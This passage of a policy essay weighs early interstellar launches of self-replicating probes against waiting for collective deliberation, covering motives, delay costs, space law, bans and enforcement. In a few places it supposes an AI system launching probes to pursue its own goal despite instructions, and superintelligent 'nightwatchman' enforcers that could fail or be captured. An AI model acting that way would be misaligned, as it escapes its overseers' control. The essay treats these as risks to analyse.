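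MacAskill gives several reasons to doubt that it would go so well. People who can alter their own beliefs and preferences may end up with views that depend heavily on where they started and on the first changes they chose. A dictator who promised to reflect would lack the pressure of open debate, because nobody could make them listen to opposing views. A settlement founded by one sect could also lack that pressure, even if every member was sincere. MacAskill also mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older generations die and newer ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, a settlement run by the same undying minds might deliberate for a million years and learn very little.

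The launchers could reduce these problems by sending a wide range of humanity's views and creating minds free to reject their founders' opinions. But nearly everyone alive at launch would still have had no say in who took part in the discussion or how the participants would reach a decision. People at home might send arguments later, but the settlement would not have to act on them. Anyone who thought humanity should leave other galaxies alone would already have been overruled in the galaxies the probes had reached. The inhabitants created there could join the discussion, but they would start with beliefs the launchers had chosen.

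Much therefore depends on whether the settlement would give up its galaxy if humanity's deliberation went against the launchers. If it would, humanity can still decide the galaxy's future, even though the launchers have claimed it. If the settlement would only take humanity's conclusion into account, the deliberation continues there, but most of humanity no longer has a say in the decision.

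## Why a group might launch early, and what waiting costs

A group that could launch probes, and trusted them to keep its values, would still need a reason not to wait for everyone else. Profit seems an unlikely reason because, as Olson points out, sending probes to other galaxies, unlike mining asteroids, can't make anybody rich in their own lifetime. The launchers might look forward to ruling distant worlds as reconstructed copies of themselves, but Olson regards that as a technological kind of afterlife.

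### Olson's case for a religious motive

Olson therefore asks what the launchers could gain at home. He thinks the early space programme's most important product was a new sense of purpose, and that a plan to settle the universe could provide a much stronger one. Its supporters would be part of a story lasting billions of years. They would also need an overwhelming moral reason for taking whole galaxies, and Olson expects somebody to supply one if people want it. He calls the result a religion, even if its members don't believe in a god.

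Olson also expects the group to become a cult. Since the launchers can't change their minds after the launch, they will want to be almost certain of their creed beforehand, and anyone with doubts threatens that certainty. This is one reason he expects them to be so secretive and intolerant of dissent. He thinks these pressures will grow as the launch approaches, even in groups that try to avoid such behaviour.

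This argument assumes that the launch is final, which is partly up to the builders. A group could launch with far less certainty if its probes could accept new orders. But the number of groups able to launch is another reason to expect an overconfident one to do so. If ten groups could launch, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance of at least one launch would be about 65%. The group that launched would probably be among the most confident of the ten.

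An AI system might also launch probes to gather resources for some other goal. Olson finds this unlikely, since it should be much easier to tell an AI to stay within a small region of space than to tell it to make everyone happy. But developers can't yet be sure that an AI will follow even simple instructions.

### The incentive to stop everyone else

A group whose probes travel at 0.5c could lose Andromeda to a rival that left two million years later with much faster probes. Olson concludes that a group determined to settle the universe in its own way would want no one else to ever launch. He sees few gentle ways of ensuring this, because even the harshest political arrangements become unreliable within a century. The group would weigh the welfare of one planet against the future of millions of galaxies. In the worst case, it might leave behind something designed to kill everyone on Earth.

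The same reasoning could lead to violence before any launch. Somebody will argue that a fight on Earth is better than a later war between galaxies, and rival groups may attack one another to prevent that war. Olson compares this with twentieth-century political movements that excused almost anything for the sake of a glorious future.

Destroying humanity could be a mistake even by the group's own standards, because its probes might fail. Suppose the group values a universe settled in its own way at 1 and one settled by the rest of humanity at *u*, and its probes have a probability *w* of founding lasting settlements. If it destroys everyone else, its expected value is *w*. If it spares them and they overtake its probes everywhere, it gets *u*. Destruction is therefore better only if *w* is greater than *u*. A group with untested machines should usually leave humanity alone if it thinks the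 rest of humanity would do even a fifth as well as itself. A group that considered everyone else's values worthless would find no reason for restraint in this calculation, however poor its own chances.

A group whose probes travel close to the maximum speed would need to delay its rivals only briefly to secure the nearest galaxies, so it would have less reason to take permanent action against them than a group with slow probes.

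### Profit, insurance and fear of rivals

Olson's argument against a profit motive is much stronger for other galaxies than for nearby stars. A settlement at Alpha Centauri could send home inventions, scientific results or entertainment that took enormous computation to produce. On the timetable used earlier, a seed sent at 0.2c would have a full Dyson swarm after 53 years, and its first large-scale results would reach Earth about four years later. An investor who discounts future income at 3% a year would value a dollar received then at about 18 cents today, and one who discounts at 10% would value it at less than half a cent. But the swarm would have several trillion times as much power as humanity uses now, so the investment could still be very profitable.

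A profit-seeking investor would not fund a settlement that took 5,000 years to reply. Discounted at 3% a year, even a payment worth the whole world economy would be worth far less than a cent today. Profit might therefore explain a launch to a nearby star but not to another galaxy. A launch to a nearby star would still be serious, because a settlement there could later send probes to other galaxies.

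The investor would also need to keep ownership of the settlement's products for decades, through any wars or changes of government. If the settlement traded with everyone on equal terms, the investor's rivals would benefit just as much without having paid for it. Investing at home would also bring much higher returns for as long as self-copying machines could still double in number every few months using unused material in the solar system.

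More people might support a launch as insurance against extinction. The philosopher Gottlieb sets out the argument in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023). A catastrophe can wipe out humanity only if it affects every place where people live, and a single catastrophe is less likely to affect all settlements if they are far apart. Founding distant settlements therefore makes extinction less likely. Gottlieb notes that this wouldn't remove every danger, since a hostile AI would probably reach the settlements too. Settling space also competes for money with other ways of preventing catastrophes, and the argument doesn't require humanity to start now.

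Some dangers could catch even very fast probes. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It is among the disasters that Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, thinks might end a civilisation spread across a galaxy. In the comments on Stone's essay, one reader suggested that probes flying apart at nearly twice the speed of light would make humanity permanently safe. Another replied that speeds do not simply add in this way. If two probes leave Earth in opposite directions at 0.7c, each sees the other receding at

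(0.7 + 0.7) / (1 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.94c,

so light, or anything else travelling at that speed, can still pass between them. The expansion of space would eventually separate them for good, but only after billions of years. A collapse that started on Earth would spread just as a radio message does. If the probes travelled at 0.99c, a collapse at any time in the first 170 million years or so after launch would reach every settlement they ever founded.

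A group could insure against the remaining dangers without claiming other galaxies. It could send one settlement to a nearby star, with orders to rebuild humanity if Earth were destroyed and otherwise to leave everything alone.

Fear of a rival might lead even people who would prefer to wait to launch early. A commenter on Armstrong's essay *To reduce astronomical waste* argues that people will launch as soon as they can, because others with different values would otherwise take the nearby stars. People excluded from research into faster probes might send slow ones and hope to copy the better technology later. Others might leave because they expect a single powerful AI to take control of the solar system.

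The value of going first depends on how much a group loses by going second. Give a value of 1 to the outcome if everyone waits, *a* to launching now and *b* to waiting while a rival launches. If the rival has a probability *p* of launching, the group does better by launching when

*p* > (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*).

When *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, a group should launch if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to launch. If the group could overtake the rival's probes on the way to most destinations, *b* might rise to 0.5, which would raise the threshold to 80%. If *b* were at least as high as *a*, the group would never gain by launching first. A group that is confident it could overtake a rival's probes therefore has much less reason to launch early.

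### What a delay costs

Some launchers might claim that waiting is wrong because every year of delay wastes resources that could support good lives. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" gives the best-known version of this argument. Bostrom considers the Virgo supercluster, the large group of galaxies around our own, which has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, and each lived for a century, every second of delay would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, the number would be far greater.

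Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than expanding quickly. The stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small share of what they could provide, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to an online encyclopaedia entry titled *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for losses from failed or flawed expansion, not from delay.

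Ord calculates that the expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies out of reach every year, or thousands of stars every second. This yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of everything humanity could reach. The share is much the same for probes travelling at any steady speed of at least 2% of the speed of light. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) says the relative loss is what matters, and so rejects a "grand strategy of haste".

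Stars also burn fuel while humanity waits. The table compares the two losses, assuming a star like the Sun lasts ten billion years.

| Wait | Share of reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost | Share of a Sun-like star's life used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 3,000 to 4,000 | 0.00001% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3 to 4 million | 0.01% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | about 4 billion | 10% |

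The last column probably overstates the waste. Armstrong points out in *To reduce astronomical waste* that most of a star's energy is in its mass, which a very advanced civilisation might be able to use. The Sun will turn less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime.

Armstrong also argues that even a small gain in speed would bring more galaxies within range than a long delay would lose. He and Sandberg calculate that raising the launch speed from 0.8c to 0.99c increases the number of galaxies within range more than fivefold. A civilisation that spent a million years achieving this would lose access to about one galaxy in 5,000 during that time. These figures assume that dark energy stays constant. If it weakened, fewer galaxies would be lost by waiting.

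### Whether reflection is worth the wait

Suppose that launching now would settle the whole reachable universe and that the result would be good. The alternative is to deliberate first and then launch. Let *ℓ* be the share of value lost through delay and *p* the probability that deliberation improves the outcome, in which case it adds a fraction *g* to the value of every galaxy. Let *r* be the probability that, during the wait, a catastrophe ends humanity that an early settlement would have survived. Waiting is better if

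(1 − *ℓ*)(1 − *r*)(1 + *pg*) > 1,

or roughly, when all these numbers are small, if *pg* is greater than *ℓ* + *r*.

If deliberation has a 10% chance of making the future 10% better, the expected benefit, *pg*, is 1%. Adding the two kinds of waste in the table gives a loss, *ℓ*, of 0.00003% for a wait of 1,000 years and 0.03% for a million. The expected benefit is about 30,000 times the loss for the shorter wait and 30 times the loss for the longer one. If there were no other risks, humanity could wait about 33 million years before the loss cancelled the benefit.

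The risk of a catastrophe matters much more. Over 1,000 years, *r* stays below 1% only if the risk averages less than about 1 in 100,000 a year. Gottlieb cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. If that risk were constant and a settlement could survive every such catastrophe, *r* would pass 1% in less than six years. If a settlement could survive only a tenth of them, it would take about 55 years for *r* to pass 1%.

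A group could therefore make a good case for launching while humanity is in serious danger. The case is much weaker during the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill would begin only after humanity had made itself safe. The danger is also a better reason to settle one star as insurance than to race to claim every galaxy.

Deliberation could also go wrong. If waiting carried a 5% chance of permanent tyranny that halved the value of the future, the expected loss would be 2.5%, more than the 1% gain. A group that distrusted the institutions running the deliberation could reasonably cite this risk. But to justify launching, it would have to show that its own plan was less likely to produce tyranny, which would be hard for a secretive cult.

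The comparison also assumes that value can be added up across time. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord makes this assumption when he treats the total value of the future as its duration multiplied by its average value at each moment. He notes that this approach leaves out any parts of morality unrelated to value, such as unbreakable rules. If launching without other people's consent broke such a rule, a high expected value would not justify it. The calculation above also treats every galaxy as equally valuable. If the billionth galaxy mattered less than the first, losing a few thousand would matter even less.

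Discounting future lives would not much strengthen the case for launching early either. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a delay of 1,000 years would remove nearly all the value of settling space. But the same rate would make anything that happens in Andromeda 2.5 million years from now practically worthless, so there would be no reason to send probes there. Ord instead counts people equally whenever they live.

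Some moral views leave even less reason to hurry. Gottlieb describes strict "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On these views, a person who never exists has lost nothing, so leaving a galaxy empty doesn't harm the people who might have lived there.

### Launching probes slow enough to overtake

A group worried about both extinction and bad values could send deliberately slow probes. Faster probes could overtake them if humanity survived and reached a better conclusion about its values, and the slow ones would still settle some of space if humanity died out. The comments on Armstrong's essay include a version of this plan, in which the first colonists leave knowing that others may arrive before them.

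The slow probes would be useful only if nobody later sent better ones. Let *e* be the chance that humanity ends without launching again, and *f* the chance that it survives but fails to overtake the first probes. If the first probes' values would achieve a fraction *k* of what humanity's considered values would, the launch is worthwhile when

*ek* > *f*(1 − *k*).

If *k* is one half, launching early is worthwhile only if extinction is more likely than failing to overtake the first probes. If *k* is one tenth, extinction must be more than nine times as likely. If the first probes would create something worse than an empty galaxy, *k* is negative and launching early is never worthwhile.

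The group could lower *f* by sending the probes only to other galaxies, since probes sent to the nearest stars would arrive before anyone could overtake them. The probes would also have to stay slow. If one settled a small satellite galaxy of the Milky Way and then built faster probes, it might spread well beyond the places the group had meant to leave open. Since outsiders could not easily check the probes' instructions, a group that meant to keep everything could claim its launch was only a precaution.

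Only about 7,500 of the 20 billion galaxies that light could reach have become unreachable in the past 2,500 years. Some people think settling a galaxy with poor values would be better than leaving it empty, so they might prefer that the ancient Greeks had settled those 7,500, even with ancient Greek morality. But for nearly all the rest, a Greek launch would have replaced a later one with better values. The Greeks also kept slaves, and a galaxy full of slaves might well be worse than an empty one.

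The argument is stronger if the group launches only to galaxies that are about to pass out of range, but only the fastest probes can reach those. A group whose probes could travel at only 0.5c would not need to launch early to galaxies at the edge of its own range, because faster probes could still reach them much later.

### Suffering and dangerous neighbours

A launch could make the universe much worse than if humanity had stayed at home. Gottlieb explains that people's judgement of this depends on how they weigh suffering against happiness. Someone might be willing to create a world where 100 people suffer terribly and everyone else lives in a utopia, but only if the utopia had at least a million people. That person requires 10,000 happy lives for each life of extreme suffering, and should oppose settling space if they expect the settlements to have a lower ratio.

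Even a small chance of a terrible outcome greatly increases the value of deliberation. Suppose an early launch has a 90% chance of producing a future worth 1 and a 10% chance of producing one worth −1. Its expected value is 0.8. If deliberation halves the risk of the bad outcome, the expected value rises to 0.9, an improvement of 12.5%. The loss from a 1,000-year delay is tiny by comparison.

Gottlieb sees some reason for optimism, because much suffering is a by-product of getting something else cheaply. People keep animals in factory farms because they want meat, and might stop if they could grow meat in a laboratory. Deliberate cruelty and harmful ideologies would be harder to end with technology, and the launchers Olson describes would be unusually committed to an ideology.

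The political scientist Daniel Deudney worries more about war and tyranny, and about settlers diverging until they have little in common. Gottlieb replies that some of these changes will happen even if nobody leaves Earth, so the relevant question is how much space settlement would add. He favours settlement, but not very confidently. He also cites an estimate, based on historical empires, that a government can't function if messages take much longer than three months to cross its territory; a message to Alpha Centauri would take more than four years.

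Stone's objection is that more settlements create more chances for somebody to cause a disaster that spreads to all of them. Besides vacuum decay, the essay mentions hostile self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. If each of *N* independent settlements has a probability *q* of causing such a disaster in a century, the chance that at least one does so is

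1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

With 100 billion settlements and a *q* of one in a trillion, this risk is almost 10% a century, and about 63% over a thousand years. A commenter on Stone's essay replied that settlements could defend themselves against some of these disasters, such as hostile probes, and that other disasters depend on doubtful physics.

The calculation also treats the settlements as independent. A single launch might found billions of settlements run by copies of the same AI, which would probably make similar decisions about dangerous experiments. Stone's argument therefore applies more to many groups launching separately than to one group launching alone. But one early launch might easily provoke other groups to launch, and if the shared AI made a serious mistake, it would repeat it in every settlement.

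### Life on other worlds

An early launch might also destroy alien life before anyone had decided how much it matters. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that widespread colonisation could not leave alien biospheres unchanged, and that settlers would probably replace them with life from Earth. In the paper's view, only the need to survive could justify this, and a civilisation with other ways to live has no such need. NASA followed a similar principle when it changed its Galileo spacecraft's final course to avoid any risk of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa.

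Gottlieb thinks microbes have no welfare because they are not conscious, and he doubts that they have any other intrinsic worth. If humans found them on Mars, he would accept a delay to study them but would not let them prevent settlement forever. Even on this view, a launch could do great harm, because probes that dismantled a planet might destroy its microbes before anyone had studied them, or kill conscious animals.

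People have discussed similar questions about directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with microbes. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) asks whether there might be a moral duty to spread life to lifeless worlds. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) notes that without such expansion, life stays on one planet, and that sending microbes would be far easier than sending intelligent beings. A group that wanted only to spread life could therefore act long before anyone could build a self-replicating probe.

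Seeding would be harder to reverse than most probe launches, because nobody can send microbes new orders. After a billion years of evolution, their descendants might be nothing like what the senders hoped for. They might become intelligent, remain microbes, or evolve into animals that suffer for hundreds of millions of years.

*SETI in vivo* (2017) suggests avoiding harm to native life by aiming microbes at regions where stars are still forming, since life would not yet have had time to develop there. This precaution would not work for self-replicating probes that visit every star in a galaxy. They would have to inspect each planet before using it and leave alone any with life. The launchers would also have to decide whether to spare lifeless planets where life might one day arise. Inspecting a planet for a thousand years would add little to a journey of millions of years, but a group racing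 against rivals might not allow its probes that much time.

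## Rules and countermeasures against an early launch

Suppose humanity agrees to send nothing to other stars, and the agreement lasts 1,000 years before it briefly loses support. Olson argues that if somebody releases one self-replicating probe during the lapse, the universe will end up the same as if nobody had ever agreed to wait. He concludes that people who want to keep space empty can't rely on persuading everyone else.

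Small risks of failure do add up over long periods. If a ban has a probability *p* of failing in any given year, the chance that it fails at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

| Chance of failure each year | Within 100 years | Within 300 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

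Even fairly good enforcement could leave a 0.1% yearly risk of an early launch. If some group tried to launch once a decade on average, and the authorities stopped 99% of attempts, the ban would have a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 years.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's result does not help predict the next. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century as enforcement improved, the chance that the ban would ever fail would be about 14%. If launching became cheaper, the risk might rise instead. If the risk is unknown but equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% a year, putting the average into the formula gives a chance of failure above 99% over 1,000 years. The true figure is about 50%, because a ban with the lower risk would almost certainly survive.

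Olson is arguing against people who want space left empty forever. A permanent ban with a constant yearly risk of a breach is certain to fail eventually, but a ban meant to protect a period of reflection has to last only as long as the reflection does. It can also survive some breaches, since Olson points out that later, faster probes may arrive first. If the rest of humanity could overtake or destroy nine out of ten forbidden probes, a 0.1% yearly risk of a launch would become a 0.01% yearly risk of a launch that mattered, and the risk over 1,000 years would fall from 63% to about 10%.

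### What space law requires now

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It doesn't mention other stars or self-replicating machines, but it would still apply if a company in a member state launched a self-replicating probe to Alpha Centauri.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, including by use or occupation. The wording doesn't limit the ban to the solar system, so a state could not lawfully claim a planet at Alpha Centauri. The treaty is much less clear about what a private company could do. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill says nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would violate it.

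Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty gives opponents of a launch their best legal argument. It makes states responsible for what their companies and private groups do in space, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise those activities. A state that let a private group launch without authorisation would be in breach. But a state could authorise the launch without anyone else's consent. Supervision would also mean little once the probe was far away, because a signal takes over four years to reach Alpha Centauri.

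The state would be liable under Article VII for damage to other member states or their people. Taking an empty star system would damage neither, and the article does not protect aliens or people not yet born. Article VIII lets the state where the probe is registered keep jurisdiction over it, and lets owners keep objects that they land or construct on a celestial body. The launchers' lawyers could argue that this includes every factory the replicator builds. On that reading, if the replicator turned most of a planet into factories, the company could own that material without anyone having claimed the planet.

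Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination and to show "due regard" for one another's interests. A state must consult others before an activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with their exploration or use of space, and others can request consultation if it doesn't. These rules don't give other states a veto, and any state can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

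Current disputes are mostly about mining in space. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 legalised it for American companies, and Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty* lists Luxembourg and Japan among the countries taking similar steps. The Artemis Accords, non-binding agreements between the United States and its partners in space exploration, also treat extraction as compatible with Article II of the treaty.

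The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to agree on principles for space resource activities. Its *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* appeared in March 2025, and a revised draft followed that October. According to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), states had not yet agreed on a proposed principle that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. The committee's draft text for the preamble, also not agreed, says the principles would create no legally binding rights or obligations. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* in April 2026, the working group's chair said the group was aiming for consensus by 2027.

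These talks matter for interstellar launches because a rule about mining could apply on any scale, from a company removing a tonne of metal from an asteroid to a replicator dismantling Mercury. If extraction never counts as appropriation, a group could use up a whole planet and still maintain that it had not appropriated it.

### MacAskill's proposals

MacAskill wants any new space law or treaty to include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Another version would allow such travel only if inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific. He thinks advocates could get the clause accepted without much resistance, since hardly anyone in space law is thinking about interstellar travel. He acknowledges that he has not examined his proposals in depth and that some may prove harmful.

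*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives two reasons to act early. Because nothing can travel faster than light, the first probes launched may escape before others can intercept them. Rivals are also more likely to agree before they know which of them will be ahead. A country that expects a 20% chance of winning everything should usually prefer a guaranteed 20% share, but once it has won, it has little reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by about 2027, based mostly on what senior international civil servants have said. The UN's current drafts on mining would achieve much less.

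Countries unwilling to restrict themselves now might accept an "if-then" rule, which takes effect only when a specified event happens. MacAskill suggests triggering the rule when an intelligence explosion starts or when the space economy grows to 1% of the size of the Earth's. He and Moorhouse suggest treating the intelligence explosion as having started once AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers.

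The 1% trigger would leave little time for negotiation. If the space economy grew as fast as the solar collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, it would go from 1% of the size of the Earth's economy to 100% in about three and a half years. The countries would therefore have to agree on the rule's details, inspectors and penalties beforehand, so that the trigger would only put them into effect.

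MacAskill also wants major new laws to expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps every 20 years. His precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States joined partly because they knew the first terms were temporary.

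A ban on launches could lapse each time it came up for renewal. If it were renewed every 20 years, it would face 50 votes in 1,000 years, and if each vote had a 1% chance of going wrong, the ban would have about a 40% chance of lapsing in that time. A group that wanted to launch would also know when to be ready. A treaty could avoid this by keeping the ban in force after its terms expired, until members agreed on new ones. But a country that liked the ban could then make it permanent by refusing every new proposal.

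MacAskill mentions that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a set number of years. This would suit a deliberation conducted largely by AI, because the expiry would depend on how much thinking had been done. The law would have to define which computation counted, or an impatient group could make it expire early by running its computers on anything.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that a civilisation restricting interstellar travel could forbid open-ended replication but still allow probes that can't copy themselves, or can do so only a limited number of times. Allowing only probes that can't copy themselves would be safer, because a limit on the number of copies might be a single line in the probe's software, which its builders could change. A limit on mass would be easier to check, but it would have to be strict,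 since MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why a seed for a new civilisation would need to weigh more than about ten grams.

### Crawford's institutions

Treaties need institutions to enforce them, and Crawford (2022) concentrates on these in *Brightening the Skies*. He is replying to Deudney, who wants to postpone settling space for at least several centuries. Crawford agrees that settlement without government would be dangerous, but thinks humanity will need stronger global institutions anyway, to deal with nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

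He proposes to build them in stages. The UN's existing space bodies would get stronger oversight powers. The UN could then give responsibility for space to its Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to self-government and no longer has any work. Since the council is one of the UN's six principal organs, this would in principle give space the same standing as matters that go to the Security Council. A world space agency could run joint projects. Eventually a federal world government would take over and admit settlements on other planets as new members.

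Crawford favours a federation because each level of government can check the others and because it can grow without being redesigned. He argues that the solar system is not too big for one, since a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and five hours to reach Pluto, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks.

That argument fails for even the nearest star system. A federal court could hear a case from Pluto, but a single exchange of messages with Alpha Centauri would take longer than two American presidential terms. Crawford's federation could therefore decide who leaves the solar system, but could not govern them in the ordinary way afterwards. It may also come too late, because Crawford expects world government to develop over about the next century, while Olson expects the first launch before this century ends. MacAskill's clause is much weaker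 than a federation, but governments could adopt it within a few years.

### Controlling launchers and inspecting payloads

Enforcers could begin with the machines that make fast travel possible. Launching the 30-gram seed considered earlier takes about 500 gigawatts of laser light for ten minutes. If the law capped lasers at 10 gigawatts, the push would take more than eight hours, and by the end the sail would be about six times as far from the Earth as the Sun is. Keeping an infrared beam on a ten-metre sail at that distance would take an array of mirrors roughly 100 kilometres across, compared with about 2 kilometres for the more powerful laser. A power cap would therefore make a launcher far larger and harder to hide.

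A group could get around the cap by pointing 50 legal lasers at the same sail, so the authorities would need to control the lasers' aim as well as their power. They would also have to watch for large stocks of antimatter, long electromagnetic tracks and fusion rockets. These controls become less effective as technology spreads. If people routinely used powerful lasers to send cargo around the solar system, banning the lasers would stop that trade.

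Inspectors could instead look at what each launcher was about to send. Current law gives them little help. Article XII opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other member states, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. That would cover a factory on Mercury but not a launcher floating in space. Under Article X, states can ask to watch a launch, but the launching state must agree to the terms. Article XI calls for states to publish information about their activities as far as is "feasible and practicable". The International Institute of Space Law (IISL) sent COPUOS a report on this article in 2026, so some lawyers are at least working on what states should disclose.

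Inspectors could not expect to find a 30-gram seed by searching every spacecraft, because it would make up about one part in three million of a 100-tonne cargo. They could instead concentrate on the few launchers capable of exceeding 1% of the speed of light. At that speed, a seed would take 440 years to reach Alpha Centauri, so others would have plenty of time to overtake it, and inspectors could ignore anything slower. Checking software would be harder, since a probe that looks like a scientific instrument might contain a replicator, and a replicator said to accept orders from home might not follow them.

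### Being ready to overtake

If a probe does escape, faster probes sent after it can often reach its destination first. Readiness to do this might also discourage anyone from launching. Sandberg finds that the richer side wins an open race, so a poorer group would have little to gain from an early launch. To deter one, the majority would need to have a launcher and a stock of probes ready and show them to its rivals.

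Deterrence would work badly on zealots. Suppose a group gains *V* if its launch succeeds, suffers a punishment worth *C* whatever happens, and expects others to overtake it with probability *q*. It will launch if

(1 − *q*)*V* > *C*.

If the group values a galaxy a million times as much as avoiding the punishment, *q* must be above 99.9999% to deter it. But even if a fleet fails to deter the group from launching, it could still overtake the group's probes and reach Andromeda first.

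The long distances also make mistakes less likely. A government that saw a nuclear attack coming might have minutes to decide what to do, but a majority with probes that travel at 0.99c could study a suspicious launch towards Andromeda at 0.5c for thousands of years before responding.

A pursuer might succeed even if it is no faster than the first probe. A contributor to the forum discussion *Relativistic Colonization* imagines one that leaves 10,000 years after the first probe and copies itself on the way, so that the copies arrive all over the target galaxy at once. The contributor estimates that the first probe's descendants would have spread at most 20,000 light years by then, about a sixth of the disc in a galaxy like ours. Copying in flight looks impractical, because the probe would have to build with gas it swept up, and a probe at 0.99c that swept up its own mass would slow to about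 0.87c. Launching many probes from home would have the same effect.

Overtaking early probes still works least well near home, and it fails at any distance if those probes already travel as fast as possible. The overtaking fleet would also be dangerous, because whoever seized it would have the fastest probes and the best launcher in the solar system.

### Guardian probes

Olson's own answer to the weakness of bans is the movement mentioned earlier, which would send out probes to keep everyone else off other worlds. These probes would have to spread everywhere but would use very few resources.

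Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar idea by considering how to catch fugitives in space. They expect competing groups either to flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand and claim as much as possible. A power that expanded first could use its settlements to stop others from escaping, and would have good reason to, because fugitives are so hard to catch once they have left. If fugitives left at 0.99c and the police followed a year later at 0.995c, the police would need 198 years to catch them, 197 light years from home. If both travelled at the maximum speed, the police would never catch up.

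Guardian probes would wait at the destination, where a small weapon might be enough to destroy a newly arrived seed. But to get there first, they would have to leave before the defector does, and therefore before humanity has finished deliberating. They would also have to copy themselves to cover a galaxy's 100 billion stars. Guardians would thus be self-replicating probes launched early, with the same problems of keeping their purpose intact.

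Sending guardian probes to keep other galaxies empty would be less harmful than most early launches if the guardians obeyed later instructions. If they didn't, humanity would be unable to settle those galaxies even if it concluded that it should. Rivals might not wait to find out what the guardians would do. To outsiders, a fleet sent to keep a galaxy empty looks much like a fleet sent to conquer it, and people who wanted to settle that galaxy would have the same reason to race against either.

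Forethought wants every probe to carry an enforcer, which it calls a nightwatchman. This would be a superintelligent AI with overwhelming power in its star system but a very narrow job. It would allow settlement, but it would let no probe leave the system without a copy of itself. This would stop an authorised settlement from becoming the base for an unauthorised launch. It would not stop a defector from launching a probe from the solar system without a nightwatchman, so the proposal works only if somebody already controls every launch from there.

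Forethought acknowledges that a flaw shared by identical nightwatchmen could ruin every settlement. Using different designs spreads the risk but makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten independent designs is flawed. Using ten designs makes sense if a flaw would lead to tyranny in only a tenth of the settlements, but it is much more dangerous than using one if a single failure could destroy them all.

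Guardians that could not copy themselves would be much less dangerous. They would be needed mainly at nearby stars, where a pursuer might not have time to overtake a seed. A seed travelling at 0.2c takes 100 years to cover 20 light years, so a pursuer at 0.99c would have to leave within about 80 years of the seed's launch to catch it. Only about 130 stars lie within 20 light years, so builders could make a guardian for each of them at home. Anyone who captured these guardians could keep others away from those stars but could not use them to take over the galaxy. But the guardians would wear out, and they might fail to find a well-hidden factory. A faster seed launched soon after them would also arrive first, so somebody would still have to control the fast launchers.

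### Keeping the enforcer in check

An organisation that could stop every launch would control the fast launchers, have access to every large factory in space and keep weapons within range of both. It would also be best placed to launch its own probes. Crawford trusts federal checks and balances to restrain a world government, while Deudney fears that threats from space settlements would push even a republican one towards tyranny. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own nightwatchmen without a guarantee that they would enforce only their narrow rules.

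Strong enforcement can easily make things worse overall. If the risk of an illegal launch is 0.1% a year, a ban has a 26% chance of failing within 300 years. Suppose a powerful enforcer cuts that risk to 0.01% a year, but has a 0.1% yearly chance of being captured by people who want to impose their own values. The risk of one or the other happening within 300 years is then 28%. Capture would also be worse than an illegal launch by a sect, because the rest of humanity might overtake the sect's probes but would have no means left to overtake the enforcer's.

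Dividing control among rivals greatly reduces this danger. Suppose five powers share the only fast launchers, and each has an independent 10% chance of being taken over by zealots during a century. If any one of them can launch alone, the chance that zealots gain the ability to launch is 41%. If a launch needs the consent of four of the five, the chance falls to about 0.05%. The real figure would be higher, because an ideology can spread between countries and governments can strike secret deals.

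The powers could set a lower threshold for stopping a launch than for allowing one, so that any two of them could block a probe while they investigated. Two stubborn governments might then block launches long after everyone else had finished deliberating. But by the earlier estimate, even a 10,000-year deadlock would lose only about 0.0003% of what humanity could reach and use, so if humanity is otherwise safe, it can make launching very difficult without losing much.
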